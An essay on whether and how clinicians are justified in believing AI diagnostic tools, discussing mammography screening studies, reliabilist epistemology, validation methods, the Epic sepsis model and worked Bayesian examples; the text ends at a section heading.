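# Clinical decision support and the epistemic justification of AI-assisted diagnosis

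## What AI diagnostic support is and what it means to justify a diagnosis

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as a flagged scan, a risk score or a list of possible diagnoses. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to large numbers of past cases instead of writing rules by hand. Hospitals mostly use these systems to assist clinicians, who still make the diagnosis. How much the software can contribute to a diagnosis is partly a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, because it depends on when a clinician has adequate grounds for believing what the software indicates. The rest of the question concerns action, since a doctor who doubts that a patient is ill may still have good reason to order a test.

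### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a loop. A clinician takes the patient's history, examines the patient, orders tests and consults colleagues, in whatever order the case requires. These steps produce a working diagnosis, often a list of candidates (a "differential diagnosis"), and each new finding makes some candidates more probable and others less. Bayes' theorem is the formal rule for these revisions. Most clinicians never do the calculation, but its main lesson is that the probability of a disease after a finding depends on how probable it was beforehand. Headache, sweating and a racing heart, for example, are the classic signs of pheochromocytoma, a tumour of the adrenal gland. A doctor who sees all three in a patient with high blood pressure, but forgets how rare the tumour is, will overestimate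 its probability.

The two standard measures of a test are *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Both are calculated from people whose condition is already known, whereas a clinician knows the result and has to infer the condition. When the result is positive, she needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. This value falls as the disease gets rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Clinicians sometimes get this wrong, and the National Academies mention doctors who mistook a false positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient for an infection.

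The loop can stop well before the clinician is certain. The clinician only needs to reduce doubt enough to choose a sensible next step, and how much is enough depends on the disease. Delay is so dangerous with a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) that doctors test and treat on fairly slight suspicion.

### Image readers, risk scores and language models

AI can be used at almost any point in this loop. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe its use from screening and triage through differential diagnosis to predicting how a disease will respond to treatment.

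Image readers are the most familiar kind of AI diagnostic support. They assess a scan, slide or photograph, often marking the suspicious area, at the stage where a radiologist or pathologist would interpret the test.

A risk score uses records, laboratory values or monitor data to estimate the probability of a condition or a future event. The Oxford System, a tool for use in labour, combines the trace of the baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions with her clinical risk factors. Its developers built it on data from 60,000 births. One weakness of risk scores is that their developers may have measured the wrong thing. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) describes American programmes that used a score to select patients for extra care. The score used past medical spending as a proxy for need. Black patients had used fewer services than equally sick white patients, so the score understated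 how ill they were.

The third kind is the large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that can discuss a case and propose diagnoses in ordinary language. It can help while a clinician is still thinking of possible diagnoses. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent answers can leave out a critical alternative, build on a false premise in the question or convey more certainty than the evidence allows, and that answers change with the wording of the prompt. An LLM's reliability is also harder to measure than a mammogram tool's, because an LLM has no single task on which a tester can count hits and misses, and therefore no single sensitivity.

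Many of these systems are *opaque*, meaning that no human can follow in useful detail how they get from input to output. This opacity comes from the way developers build the models. Older programs used variables that people had picked, whereas a deep neural network learns its own features from raw images or signals over many layers, and those features need not match anything a radiologist has a name for. Publishing the code would not solve the problem, because an engineer with full access could repeat every calculation and still be unable to say why one shadow counted as suspicious and another did not. Opacity also varies by degree, and a score that adds up five weighted risk factors has hardly any.

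### Who looks first and who decides

The same tool can play quite different roles in a clinician's work. Breast screening is a good example, because in many European programmes two radiologists already read every mammogram, and software could be added at several points. In Germany, if either reader suspects cancer, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

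One option is *triage*, in which the software's risk score determines how much human attention each scan gets. In the Swedish MASAI trial, two radiologists read each scan with the top risk score, and one radiologist read each of the others. In other schemes, the software clears low-risk scans without a radiologist, and in some simulations it also recalls the women with the highest scores without one.

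The software can also act as *first reader*, followed by a radiologist who knows its result. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied something close to this among 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged more than half of all scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The radiologists' readings were hardly independent of these tags, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan, compared with 30 seconds on one the software had left unclassified. But they still checked the software's results. In the group screened with AI support, they sent 8,032 tagged scans to the conference, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer.

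The appeal of using AI as a *second reader*, in place of one of the two radiologists, is that its reading is independent of the other radiologist's. Protocols differ in how they handle disagreement between the two. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tests a version in which the software's result counts only if it matches the first radiologist's; otherwise a second human reads the scan as before. Another version omits the second human reading and recalls the woman if either the software or the radiologist finds something.

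Last, the software can run as a *background check*, which alerts radiologists only when they clear a scan that it rates as suspicious. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran one in Aberdeen behind two human readers. Among 10,889 women, it flagged 1,345 whom routine reading had not recalled. Radiologists looked again, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. The German software had a similar "safety net", which alerted a single radiologist just after she had marked a scan as unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Both cancer counts may be low, since women who were not recalled had no further tests at that point. The counts amount to about one cancer for every 11 alerts in Germany and one for every 122 in Aberdeen.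 A large gap is to be expected, because the German software raised its safety net on 1.5% of scans, while the Scottish setting flagged about 12% of women whom two people had already cleared. The weight of a flag as evidence therefore depends on the software's threshold and on who has already read the scan.

The arrangement also affects results. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations. Using AI for triage found as many cancers as ordinary double reading, with 11% fewer recalls. Using AI as the second reader also found as many cancers, but its effect on recalls could have been anything from a 10% fall to a 39% rise. Most of the studies used past scans, so these figures provide little evidence of how radiologists behave when they use the software.

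### Being justified, being right and being allowed

A person has *epistemic justification* for a belief when they have adequate grounds for thinking it true. In *Epistemic Justification*, Long gives the example of Kim, who hears from a police officer that her husband has been in a terrible crash and immediately believes that he escaped unharmed. The belief comforts her and may even be in her interest, but she has no grounds for thinking it true, so she would be right only by luck.

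A belief can be true but unjustified, or justified but false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) gives the example of Julia, who believes that her birthday is 15 July because her birth certificate, her medical records and her whole family agree on it. The date is wrong because someone made a mistake when she was born. Doctors are in the same position when good evidence points to the wrong disease, so a wrong diagnosis does not by itself prove bad reasoning.

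A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Suppose a radiologist believes that a patient has breast cancer because of a mark on the scan. The mark looks exactly like a tumour but is harmless, and the patient has a real tumour elsewhere in the same breast that nobody has noticed. The radiologist has good grounds for her belief, but it is true only by luck. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, and generally deny that the beliefs in them count as knowledge.

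Confidence also differs from justification, because clinicians can be more or less confident than their grounds warrant. According to the National Academies, overconfidence is especially likely in clinicians who get no feedback on their past diagnoses. Justification comes in degrees, and Long suggests that when the grounds for and against a belief are balanced, the rational course is to suspend judgement.

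Moral or legal permission to act is different from justification for believing a diagnosis. A doctor may start treating an infection she thinks is unlikely if waiting is dangerous. She may also be certain of a diagnosis but have no right to treat it because the patient has refused. Clinicians tend to see the responsibility for acting as theirs alone. In *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed 13 obstetricians and midwives about a tool like the Oxford System, which none of them had used in the study. One obstetrician said that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'"

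### Where the grounds have to be

Philosophers disagree about whether a person must be able to identify what justifies her belief. On the version of *internalism* that matters most for medicine, she must be able to find it by reflecting on her experience, memories and reasons. *Externalists* deny this. According to *reliabilism*, the best-known externalist view, a belief is justified when the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer can tell.

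The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes the standard test case, the philosopher Laurence BonJour's example of Norman. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power, or that anyone could. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expected readers to agree that this belief is unjustified. Some externalists do agree, and add an internal condition to their theory. Others respond with Amia Srinivasan's example of Nour, a young woman who leaves a dinner convinced that her host is racist. Nour has picked up on real cues, though she cannot say what they were, and Srinivasan holds that her belief is justified.

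A clinician with an opaque tool looks a little like Norman, though she usually knows something about the tool's record. The dispute is sharper in the case of two radiologists who have the same training, have read the same studies and see the same flag from the same product. A software update has ruined one of the two copies, and neither radiologist knows. Internalists will say that both are equally justified in believing the flag. On a simple reliabilist view, only the radiologist with the working copy is justified. Both views are hard to reject entirely, because the radiologist with the broken copy has done nothing wrong, yet her patient's diagnosis comes from a broken machine. The philosopher Juan Durán's computational reliabilism applies reliabilism to algorithms and uses signs external to an algorithm to show that it is reliable.

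New information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief is called a *defeater*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of a bowl labelled "sugar". You are justified in believing that it holds sugar until you taste salt in your coffee. The salty coffee is a *rebutting* defeater because it counts directly against the belief. An *undercutting* defeater instead attacks the link between the evidence and the belief. For example, the developers of Google's skin app DermAssist trained it on 16,530 images, of which 46 showed the darkest type of skin. A doctor who learns this has much less reason to rely on the app if it finds nothing on her dark-skinned patient, even though she has no new evidence that the patient has melanoma.

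### A flagged mammogram

Suppose a woman in her fifties, with no symptoms, comes in for routine breast screening. A radiologist reads her mammogram as normal. An AI tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity then flags it and marks an area in the left breast, without giving reasons. The radiologist looks at the area again, and it still seems normal to her.

The case is invented, but its figures are within the range of real ones. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* cites a system with 89.7% sensitivity and 96.5% specificity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a Google system reached 54.1% sensitivity and 94.3% specificity on British mammograms, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. The researchers followed the women for 39 months, and cancers that surfaced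 long after the scan probably account for much of the low sensitivity of both the system and the reader.

The AI's flag is some evidence that the patient has cancer, and the radiologist's own reading is some evidence that she does not, so each could defeat a belief based on the other. The radiologist does not have to conclude either way and could suspend judgement instead. Recalling the patient could be right even if the radiologist thinks cancer unlikely, because a recall leads to more tests and not straight to treatment.

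She would also need to know how common cancer is among women like this one, whether the tool was tested on similar patients with similar machines, and whether anything has changed since. The tool's two percentages don't include any of this. de Vries and colleagues were concerned enough about later changes that they halted all changes to the mammography equipment during their study. She might also want to know how often she herself misses cancers of this sort and what in the marked area triggered the flag, though if the tool is opaque, nobody may be able to explain the flag to her.

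## Whether a tool's reliability is enough to justify belief

The radiologist cannot follow how the software came to flag the mammogram, but according to computational reliabilism, she may not need to if the software is reliable. People can judge its reliability by testing it and looking at how its developers built it and where it has worked before. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed this view for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

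### Explaining one algorithm with another

Durán and Jongsma begin by objecting to the usual remedy for opacity, which is to attach a second program that shows what drove the opaque algorithm's output. This explainer may draw a heatmap over a scan, or report that the size, shape and colour of a mole led to the label "melanoma". A doctor who looks at the heatmap comes to believe that she can see why the algorithm flagged the scan, but she has been given no reason to think that the heatmap depicts what happened inside the algorithm. The explainer may leave out variables that mattered, and it is itself software whose workings she cannot follow. She could ask for a third program to explain the second, but then she would need a fourth. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, see two ways to end this regress. The first is to keep adding explainers until one is simple enough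 for people to check, by which time the chain is too long to be useful, and the second is to take an explainer on faith.

This is a good argument against taking heatmaps at face value, but it is weaker as a general proof. P need not be as opaque as A, since it can be a list of three weighted factors that anyone can read. P may still be unfaithful to A, but engineers can test this by blanking out the part of the scan that P marks as decisive and checking whether A's output changes. Without examining the inner workings of either program, this test can provide evidence that P is a reliable guide to A, which is the sort of evidence a reliabilist accepts. The regress therefore shows that an explanation needs support from elsewhere, but it does not show that explanations are useless.

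Durán and Jongsma waver on whether computational reliabilism requires transparency. They say in their abstract that it does not, but later in the paper they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, a reply to comments from other philosophers and ethicists, Durán and Jongsma (2021) returned to the first position and presented their view as an alternative to making the algorithm transparent.

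### Dose-AI and the four indicators

Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary black-box system that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. Computational reliabilism implies that hospital staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In Durán and Formanek's formal version, the next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than the next results from an unreliable system that has so far been right by luck.

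A reliable tool gives better grounds for belief than lucky guessing does, but this is a low standard, since even a system that got only 60% of doses right would be more reliable than guessing. Being right "most of the time" would be an alarmingly low standard for chemotherapy, so the view that reliability is enough to justify belief needs a threshold from somewhere else.

It also needs evidence that dose-AI is reliable, and this is the job of the *reliability indicators*. Durán and Jongsma take over four:

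- **Verification and validation.** Verification compares a program's answers with solutions that are already known. Validation compares them with experimental data, which for dose-AI would include how patients fared on the doses it recommended.
- **Robustness analysis.** This is a check on whether a result reflects the core features of the problem or is an artefact of the model. If the recommended dose jumps when an engineer changes some trivial assumption, something is wrong.
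- **A history of successful and failed implementations.** Methods that have worked before lend support to a new system that uses them, and known failures count against systems that repeat them. Durán's later work cites Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.
- **Expert knowledge.** This covers the judgements of specialists who assess the system and its results. Durán and Jongsma care most about this one, because much of what doctors know does not fit into a formal theory that a programmer could code.

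### Two definitions of justification

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) contrasts the transparency view with his own, computational reliabilism. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if (a) something shows, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and (b) the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path. On computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing the output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, which requires that people have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in accordance with reliability indicators. The preprint of this chapter (Durán, 2025) used "algorithm" instead of "algorithmic system". The change is small but useful for medicine, because a good algorithm can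 still give bad results if a hospital gives it bad scans.

The four indicators are now three broad types. *Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates, benchmarking and the handling of data. *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how well the system incorporates accepted concepts and theories, and the expertise of the people who built it. The *social construction of reliability* covers how a wider community debates the outputs, tries to replicate them and compares them with its other beliefs. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other doctors warned that the drug could expose some patients to herpes infections, and the team behind the finding accepted this limitation. Durán thinks that technical performance is necessary for justification but not sufficient, even when combined with good scientific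 practice.

Durán uses "reliability" to mean a *propensity* to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. He distinguishes this from a track record, which on his view is only evidence of reliability. Suppose an AI tool for reading mammograms has been right about its first thousand scans, all from one make of scanner. Its record is excellent, but if the hospital is about to buy a different make, its propensity to be right across the relevant cases may be poor. A new system with no record could have a high propensity.

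A tool that tends to be right can still make mistakes. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that one egregious mistake can be enough to stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 without checking that it could handle the new rocket's speed, a fault that formal verification would have caught. The reply works well for bugs like this one, but less well for a mammogram reader with 90% sensitivity, which misses one cancer in ten even when everybody has done their job.

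### The network that sorted faces

Durán's main test case comes from outside medicine. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 were of people without convictions, and the rest were of people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an AUC of 0.954, using features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth.

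An AUC of 0.954 means that if you draw one photograph at random from each group, the network gives the criminal's photograph the higher "criminal" score about 95% of the time. Durán makes the common mistake of taking it to mean that the network labelled about 95% of people correctly. How often its labels are correct depends on where the developers set the cut-off and on the proportion of criminals among the people it sorts. An AUC of 0.954 is still very good by ordinary technical standards. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, about chance level. This was evidence that the original result did not come from overfitting, in which a network learns the quirks of its training examples.

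Durán nevertheless denies that this would justify anyone in believing that a given person is a criminal, and calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". Developers can manufacture accuracy by choosing their data and tuning their settings. Even when the accuracy is genuine, the theory behind it can be false, as it was when astronomers used Ptolemy's model to predict the positions of the planets. Most importantly, what counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection with anything that lawyers, psychologists or criminologists know about crime.

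He also uses the case against transparency, arguing that Wu and Zhang tried to justify the network's outputs by the same inner functions that produced them. This is hard to accept, because an AUC comes from comparing outputs with known labels, an external test that belongs with his own indicators of technical performance. He even grants in a footnote that an explanation tool might have shown that the network ignored everything relevant. The example is much more interesting as a problem for reliabilism.

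### Whether expert reasons come back in

Suppose the network sorted faces correctly most of the time in every population anyone tried. It would then be reliable in the ordinary sense, and a plain reliabilist would have to say that its outputs are justified. Durán and Pozzi wrote that the network "can be deemed reliable due to highly accurate predictions", though they added that nobody should trust its outputs. Durán's chapter treats the network as unreliable, which is possible because its notion of reliability includes scientific grounding and acceptance by a community of experts. But these look very much like the reasons a thoughtful expert would give for or against believing something, and reliabilism was supposed to explain justification without appealing to such reasons.

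Part of the answer is that "internal" and "external" have two meanings here. Durán uses them for what is inside or outside the *algorithm*, while the dispute about Norman the clairvoyant was over whether the grounds for a belief have to be available to the *believer*. A radiologist who can cite three validation studies has grounds that are outside the algorithm but available to her. Durán can therefore consistently welcome expert reasons without opening the black box. But his view is then no longer a simple reliabilism, and he comes close to saying so in one passage. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI that has no biology built in and only finds patterns. Researchers could believe its suggestions once they had checked them against medical knowledge and clinical trials, but he notes that this "shifts the reliability of the algorithmic system to a human agent".

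A better reply for the reliabilist is to treat expert reasons as evidence about reliability, not as part of it. If nothing we know connects noses with burglary, the most likely explanation of the high AUC is some other difference between the two sets of photographs, such as where they came from. The random-label test would not detect that difference. The network would then do badly on new faces, which we can predict because of what we know about crime. Durán doubts, in another footnote, that the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more varied set of faces, but he doesn't rest his case on this because he thinks the belief is unjustified "regardless of how accurate" the network is.

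Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and an image-reading tool might pick up a real sign of cancer that no textbook lists. If scientific grounding is part of reliability, a doctor would not be justified in believing such a tool, however well it did in trials. If grounding is only evidence of reliability, good enough trials could make up for the lack of it. The second view seems closer to how medicine treats drugs.

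Expert knowledge is still hard to do without. Durán describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk and rated those with asthma as low risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care that patients with asthma received. A hospital that sent them home because of this prediction would have taken away the care that kept their risk low. A doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthma could have spotted this problem, which the model's accuracy did not reveal.

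### Which patients count

A tool's reliability depends on the range of cases considered, and every patient belongs to many such ranges. Epistemologists call this the *generality problem*. Suppose a skin-cancer app is right for 95% of its users overall, but for 96% of those with light skin, who make up nineteen in twenty users, and only 76% of the others. A doctor relies on it to diagnose a dark-skinned man of 70 from a photograph taken in poor light. Her belief comes from a process that is right 95% of the time, but also from one that is right 76% of the time, and presumably from one that does worse still with older dark-skinned men in poor light. If she narrowed the group to only this man and this photograph, the app's reliability would be 100% if it was right about him and zero if it was wrong, so calling her belief justified would mean only that it was true.

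These figures are invented, but such gaps are a real danger when developers have few examples from a group, as DermAssist's developers did for people with the darkest skin.

Durán answers that a system may be only locally reliable. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. By his account, it succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local clinicians thought best. This answer is sensible, but it leaves open how narrowly to define "local". Buijsman, another philosopher, has argued that judging reliability requires a method for fixing the range of cases over which to measure it. Durán quotes him but sets the matter aside as a methodological one, though it is hard to see how anyone could apply the definition to a particular patient until it is settled.

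A rough rule might be enough for clinical purposes. The doctor should use the tool's measured performance in the narrowest tested group that she knows her patient belongs to, which here is 76%. But narrower groups have smaller test samples, so their measured rates are less certain. If the app had been tested on 46 dark-skinned people and been right about 40, its true rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 94%.

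In a commentary on the 2021 paper, Grote suggested that software could help by reporting the uncertainty of its output for each case. Durán and Jongsma accepted this as an addition to their list of indicators, and agreed with Grote that it would not be enough by itself. An uncertainty estimate for each case is more specific than an average over a group, but it may well be least accurate for the kinds of patients who are rarest in the system's training data, and those are the patients the doctor is worried about.

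The rough rule also refers to what the doctor *knows*, about her patient and about the tests. Durán's definition contains nothing of the kind.

### Whether the clinician needs grounds of her own

Read literally, the definition sets no requirements for the clinician. If dose-AI is reliable, an oncologist who believes its doses because she likes the colour of the screen is as justified as a colleague who has read every trial. Externalists can accept this, as they can accept the conclusion about the two radiologists and their copies of the software, because they hold, as Frise (2018) notes, that even mentally alike people can differ in their justification. The result is still odd for a profession that expects its members to have reasons for their beliefs.

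Durán does not always write as though he accepts this. In the chapter he says that we have justification "by identifying" the methods and competencies that make a system reliable, which requires someone to identify them. Durán and Jongsma also say that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure and should understand the input data and its quality. They agree with Lang, another commentator, that it would be "over-demanding" to expect doctors to be programmers as well. But they present these requirements as a matter of responsibility and training, and do not say whether a doctor who fails to meet them lacks a justified belief or is merely careless.

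The main advantage of computational reliabilism was supposed to be that it escapes the regress of explainers. But if a clinician needs grounds for thinking that dose-AI is reliable, she also needs grounds for thinking that the validation study was sound, and then for trusting the people who recorded its outcomes, which is another regress. A strict externalist can reply that the study only has to be sound, whether or not the clinician has grounds for thinking so. But a defender of heatmaps can likewise reply that P only has to be faithful to A. If both sides are judged by the same standard, the regress is no reason to prefer either view.

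The remaining case for the indicators is practical. People know how to run validation studies, and Durán and Pozzi point out that the indicators come from independent sources, so agreement among them is some evidence of reliability. They also describe a weakness they call the "tyranny of the few": nobody ever has all the relevant indicators, so the few available carry too much weight. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, also questions how warrant is transmitted. Good coding practice may be a reason to trust a system in general, but it is not obvious how it justifies the claim that a particular patient has cancer.

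### Ferrario's degrees of belief

Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, addresses the clinician's grounds for belief by requiring users to assess the system through a reliable process, whereas Durán requires the system itself to be reliable. The assessment produces a degree of confidence, or credence, between 0 and 1. A doctor might be confident that a fracture reader is technically dependable because it hasn't gone down in months, yet doubt its accuracy because it has recently mislabelled some images. Her overall credence that the system is trustworthy depends on both judgments.

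Suppose a company installs many copies of the fracture reader and sets a minimum standard for each copy. As equipment and patients change, some copies fall below the standard. At any time, each copy has an objective probability *r* of still meeting it. A credence *c* that a copy meets the standard is "vindicated" if it equals *r*. An assessment process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of credences within a small margin *ε* of *r*, and a credence is justified if and only if a reliable assessment process caused it.

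Suppose *r* is 0.8 for the copy in one hospital, and three doctors have credences of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.3. With a margin *ε* of 0.1, the first two credences are close enough to *r* and the third is not. Ferrario also proposes a measure of the process as a whole. In its simplest version, each doctor scores 1 minus the gap between their credence *c* and *r*, which gives 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5. The average is about 0.78, and dividing it by 1 + *ε* gives about 0.71.

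This account handles the awkward cases well. The oncologist who likes the colour of the screen is not justified, because colour is a very poor basis for assessing software. The two radiologists read the same studies and formed their credences in the same way, so they are equally justified, provided that this way of assessing software usually works. The one with the ruined copy was unlucky. Reading studies and relying on certificates is also about all a busy clinician can do, since she cannot audit the training data before each decision.

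The account also has problems. Nobody knows the value of *r*, and Ferrario grants that its use is primarily theoretical, although researchers could estimate it from a system's history of malfunctions and retraining. The generality problem still applies, because "reading the studies" and "reading the studies without checking for updates" are different processes and the radiologists used both. Ferrario acknowledges that the account shares the limitations of other externalist theories. The credence it justifies is about the system, so a doctor who is justified in being 80% confident that the fracture reader meets its standard still has to work out how likely it is that this particular wrist is broken.

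### From belief to action

Durán and Jongsma hold that a justified belief in a system's result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm, and both would say they are putting safety first. Neither more evidence of the algorithm's reliability nor an explanation of how it works would settle their disagreement, because they disagree about which risk to run. Patients' values also matter, since the treatment that adds the most months of life is wrong for someone who would rather suffer less.

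It is less obvious that justified belief is *necessary*. Durán and Jongsma write that a physician is not morally justified in giving a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient. Taken strictly, this rules out antibiotics for a baby with a one-in-ten chance of sepsis, because nine in ten such babies would gain nothing from them. The requirement is more plausible if it means that the doctor needs good grounds for believing the risk is about one in ten. Whether that risk is high enough to treat depends on how dangerous the infection is and how much harm the antibiotics might do.

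## What validation shows about a tool and about one patient

The radiologist in the mammogram case knows that her software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. How much she can rely on those figures depends on how researchers got them. Tests of diagnostic tools range roughly from cheap ones that provide weak evidence to expensive ones that provide strong evidence. Computational reliabilism would count them all as reliability indicators, but they support different claims, and none is directly about the woman whose scan is on the screen.

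### From a held-out test set to a randomised trial

The weakest form of validation uses a *held-out test set*, a share of the developers' own data that they put aside before building the tool. A high score rules out overfitting to the training cases, provided the developers leave the set alone until they have finished. If they try twenty versions and keep the one that scores best, they have in effect trained on the test. The test cases also come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training cases. If one hospital sent all its suspected cancers to a particular scanner, the software could learn to recognise the scanner and still score well on the test set.

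*External validation* tests a tool on patients from other places or periods, and it would expose the scanner trick unless the new hospital had the same habit. But researchers usually do it with stored records, which can be tidier than the information doctors had at the time. A blood result may be stored under the time a nurse drew the blood, even though the doctor saw the result three hours later. A risk score that uses the result will then seem to give its warning earlier than it could on the ward.

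A hospital can catch such problems by *silent running*. It connects the software to its live systems, hides the output from clinicians and later compares the output with what happened to the patients. Missing fields and late results then reduce the tool's measured performance as they would in real use. Because clinicians don't see the output, it can't distort the comparison by changing how they treat patients, but the hospital also can't learn how they would respond to it.

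In a *prospective study*, clinicians use the tool on new patients under a plan fixed in advance. Researchers can count how often clinicians accept a flag and how many cases of disease they find. The weak point is the comparison group. In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, so the two groups of women could have differed in other ways. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but could only adjust for differences they had measured.

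In a *randomised trial*, chance decides which patients or clinicians get the software, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Such a trial gives the best evidence that the software causes a change in detection or in patients' health. It does not show whether the effect would be the same with other staff and patients, or after the manufacturer changes the product.

A trial compares reading with the software to reading without it. Radiologists can find more cancers with the software even if most of its flags are false. A radiologist could therefore have excellent grounds for using the software without having adequate grounds for believing any one of its flags.

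### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of what external validation can reveal comes from a sepsis warning model. The American company Epic built the model into its electronic health record software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

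Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. About one alarm in eight was correct. Many of the correct alarms were redundant because clinicians had already started treatment. Of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, the model identified only 183 in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

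Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined this redundancy further, using Michigan data. The model's AUC was about 0.87 when they included scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to around chance for scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent performance seems to have come from signs that doctors were already worried. Such an alarm can be correct most of the time and still give the doctor no new grounds for her belief, because her own suspicion helped set it off.

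Epic overhauled the model in 2022. According to the news outlet STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures describe the old version, and neither they nor Epic's changes are evidence of how well the new one works.

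### From error rates to one woman's risk

Suppose the mammogram tool's figures of 90% and 95% have held up at every stage of validation. The radiologist still has to use them to work out the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a flagged woman has cancer. The easiest way is to imagine 10,000 women, first in a screening programme where 1% have cancer and then in a clinic for women with suspicious symptoms, where 20% do.

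| | Screening (1%) | Clinic (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 100 | 2,000 |
| of whom the tool flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| Women without cancer | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| of whom the tool flags | 495 | 400 |
| Chance that a flagged woman has cancer | 90 of 585, about 15% | 1,800 of 2,200, about 82% |

The software is the same in both columns. In the clinic, a flag is a fairly good reason to believe that a woman has cancer. In screening, five in six flagged women do not have cancer, so a flag is a poor reason to believe that a woman has it, although it is a good reason to believe that her risk is about fifteen times what it was before the flag.

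Bayes' theorem gives the same result in a form that is easier to reuse. The tool flags 90% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it, so a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 90/5, or 18. In screening, the odds are 1 to 99 before the flag and 18 to 99 after it, a probability of about 15%.

The woman in the example, however, differs from the average screening patient because a radiologist has already read her mammogram as normal. Assume that radiologists at this clinic catch 80% of cancers and clear 95% of healthy women. Of the 10,000 women, they clear 20 with cancer and 9,405 without. If the software's mistakes are independent of theirs, it flags 18 of the 20 and about 470 of the 9,405. The chance of cancer after a normal reading and a flag is then 18 in 488, or just under 4%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A tumour too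 faint for a radiologist to notice is probably harder for software to detect too, which would lower the figure. But radiologists may already have declined to clear some of the healthy women whom the software would wrongly flag, which would raise it.

The table also uses the same sensitivity and specificity for screening and the clinic, but these may differ. Women who come to a clinic with a lump tend to have larger tumours than women with no symptoms, and larger tumours are easier to see. Sensitivity measured in the clinic could therefore be higher than the tool's sensitivity in screening, and this difference would add to the effect of the change in prevalence.

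### Calibration and subgroups

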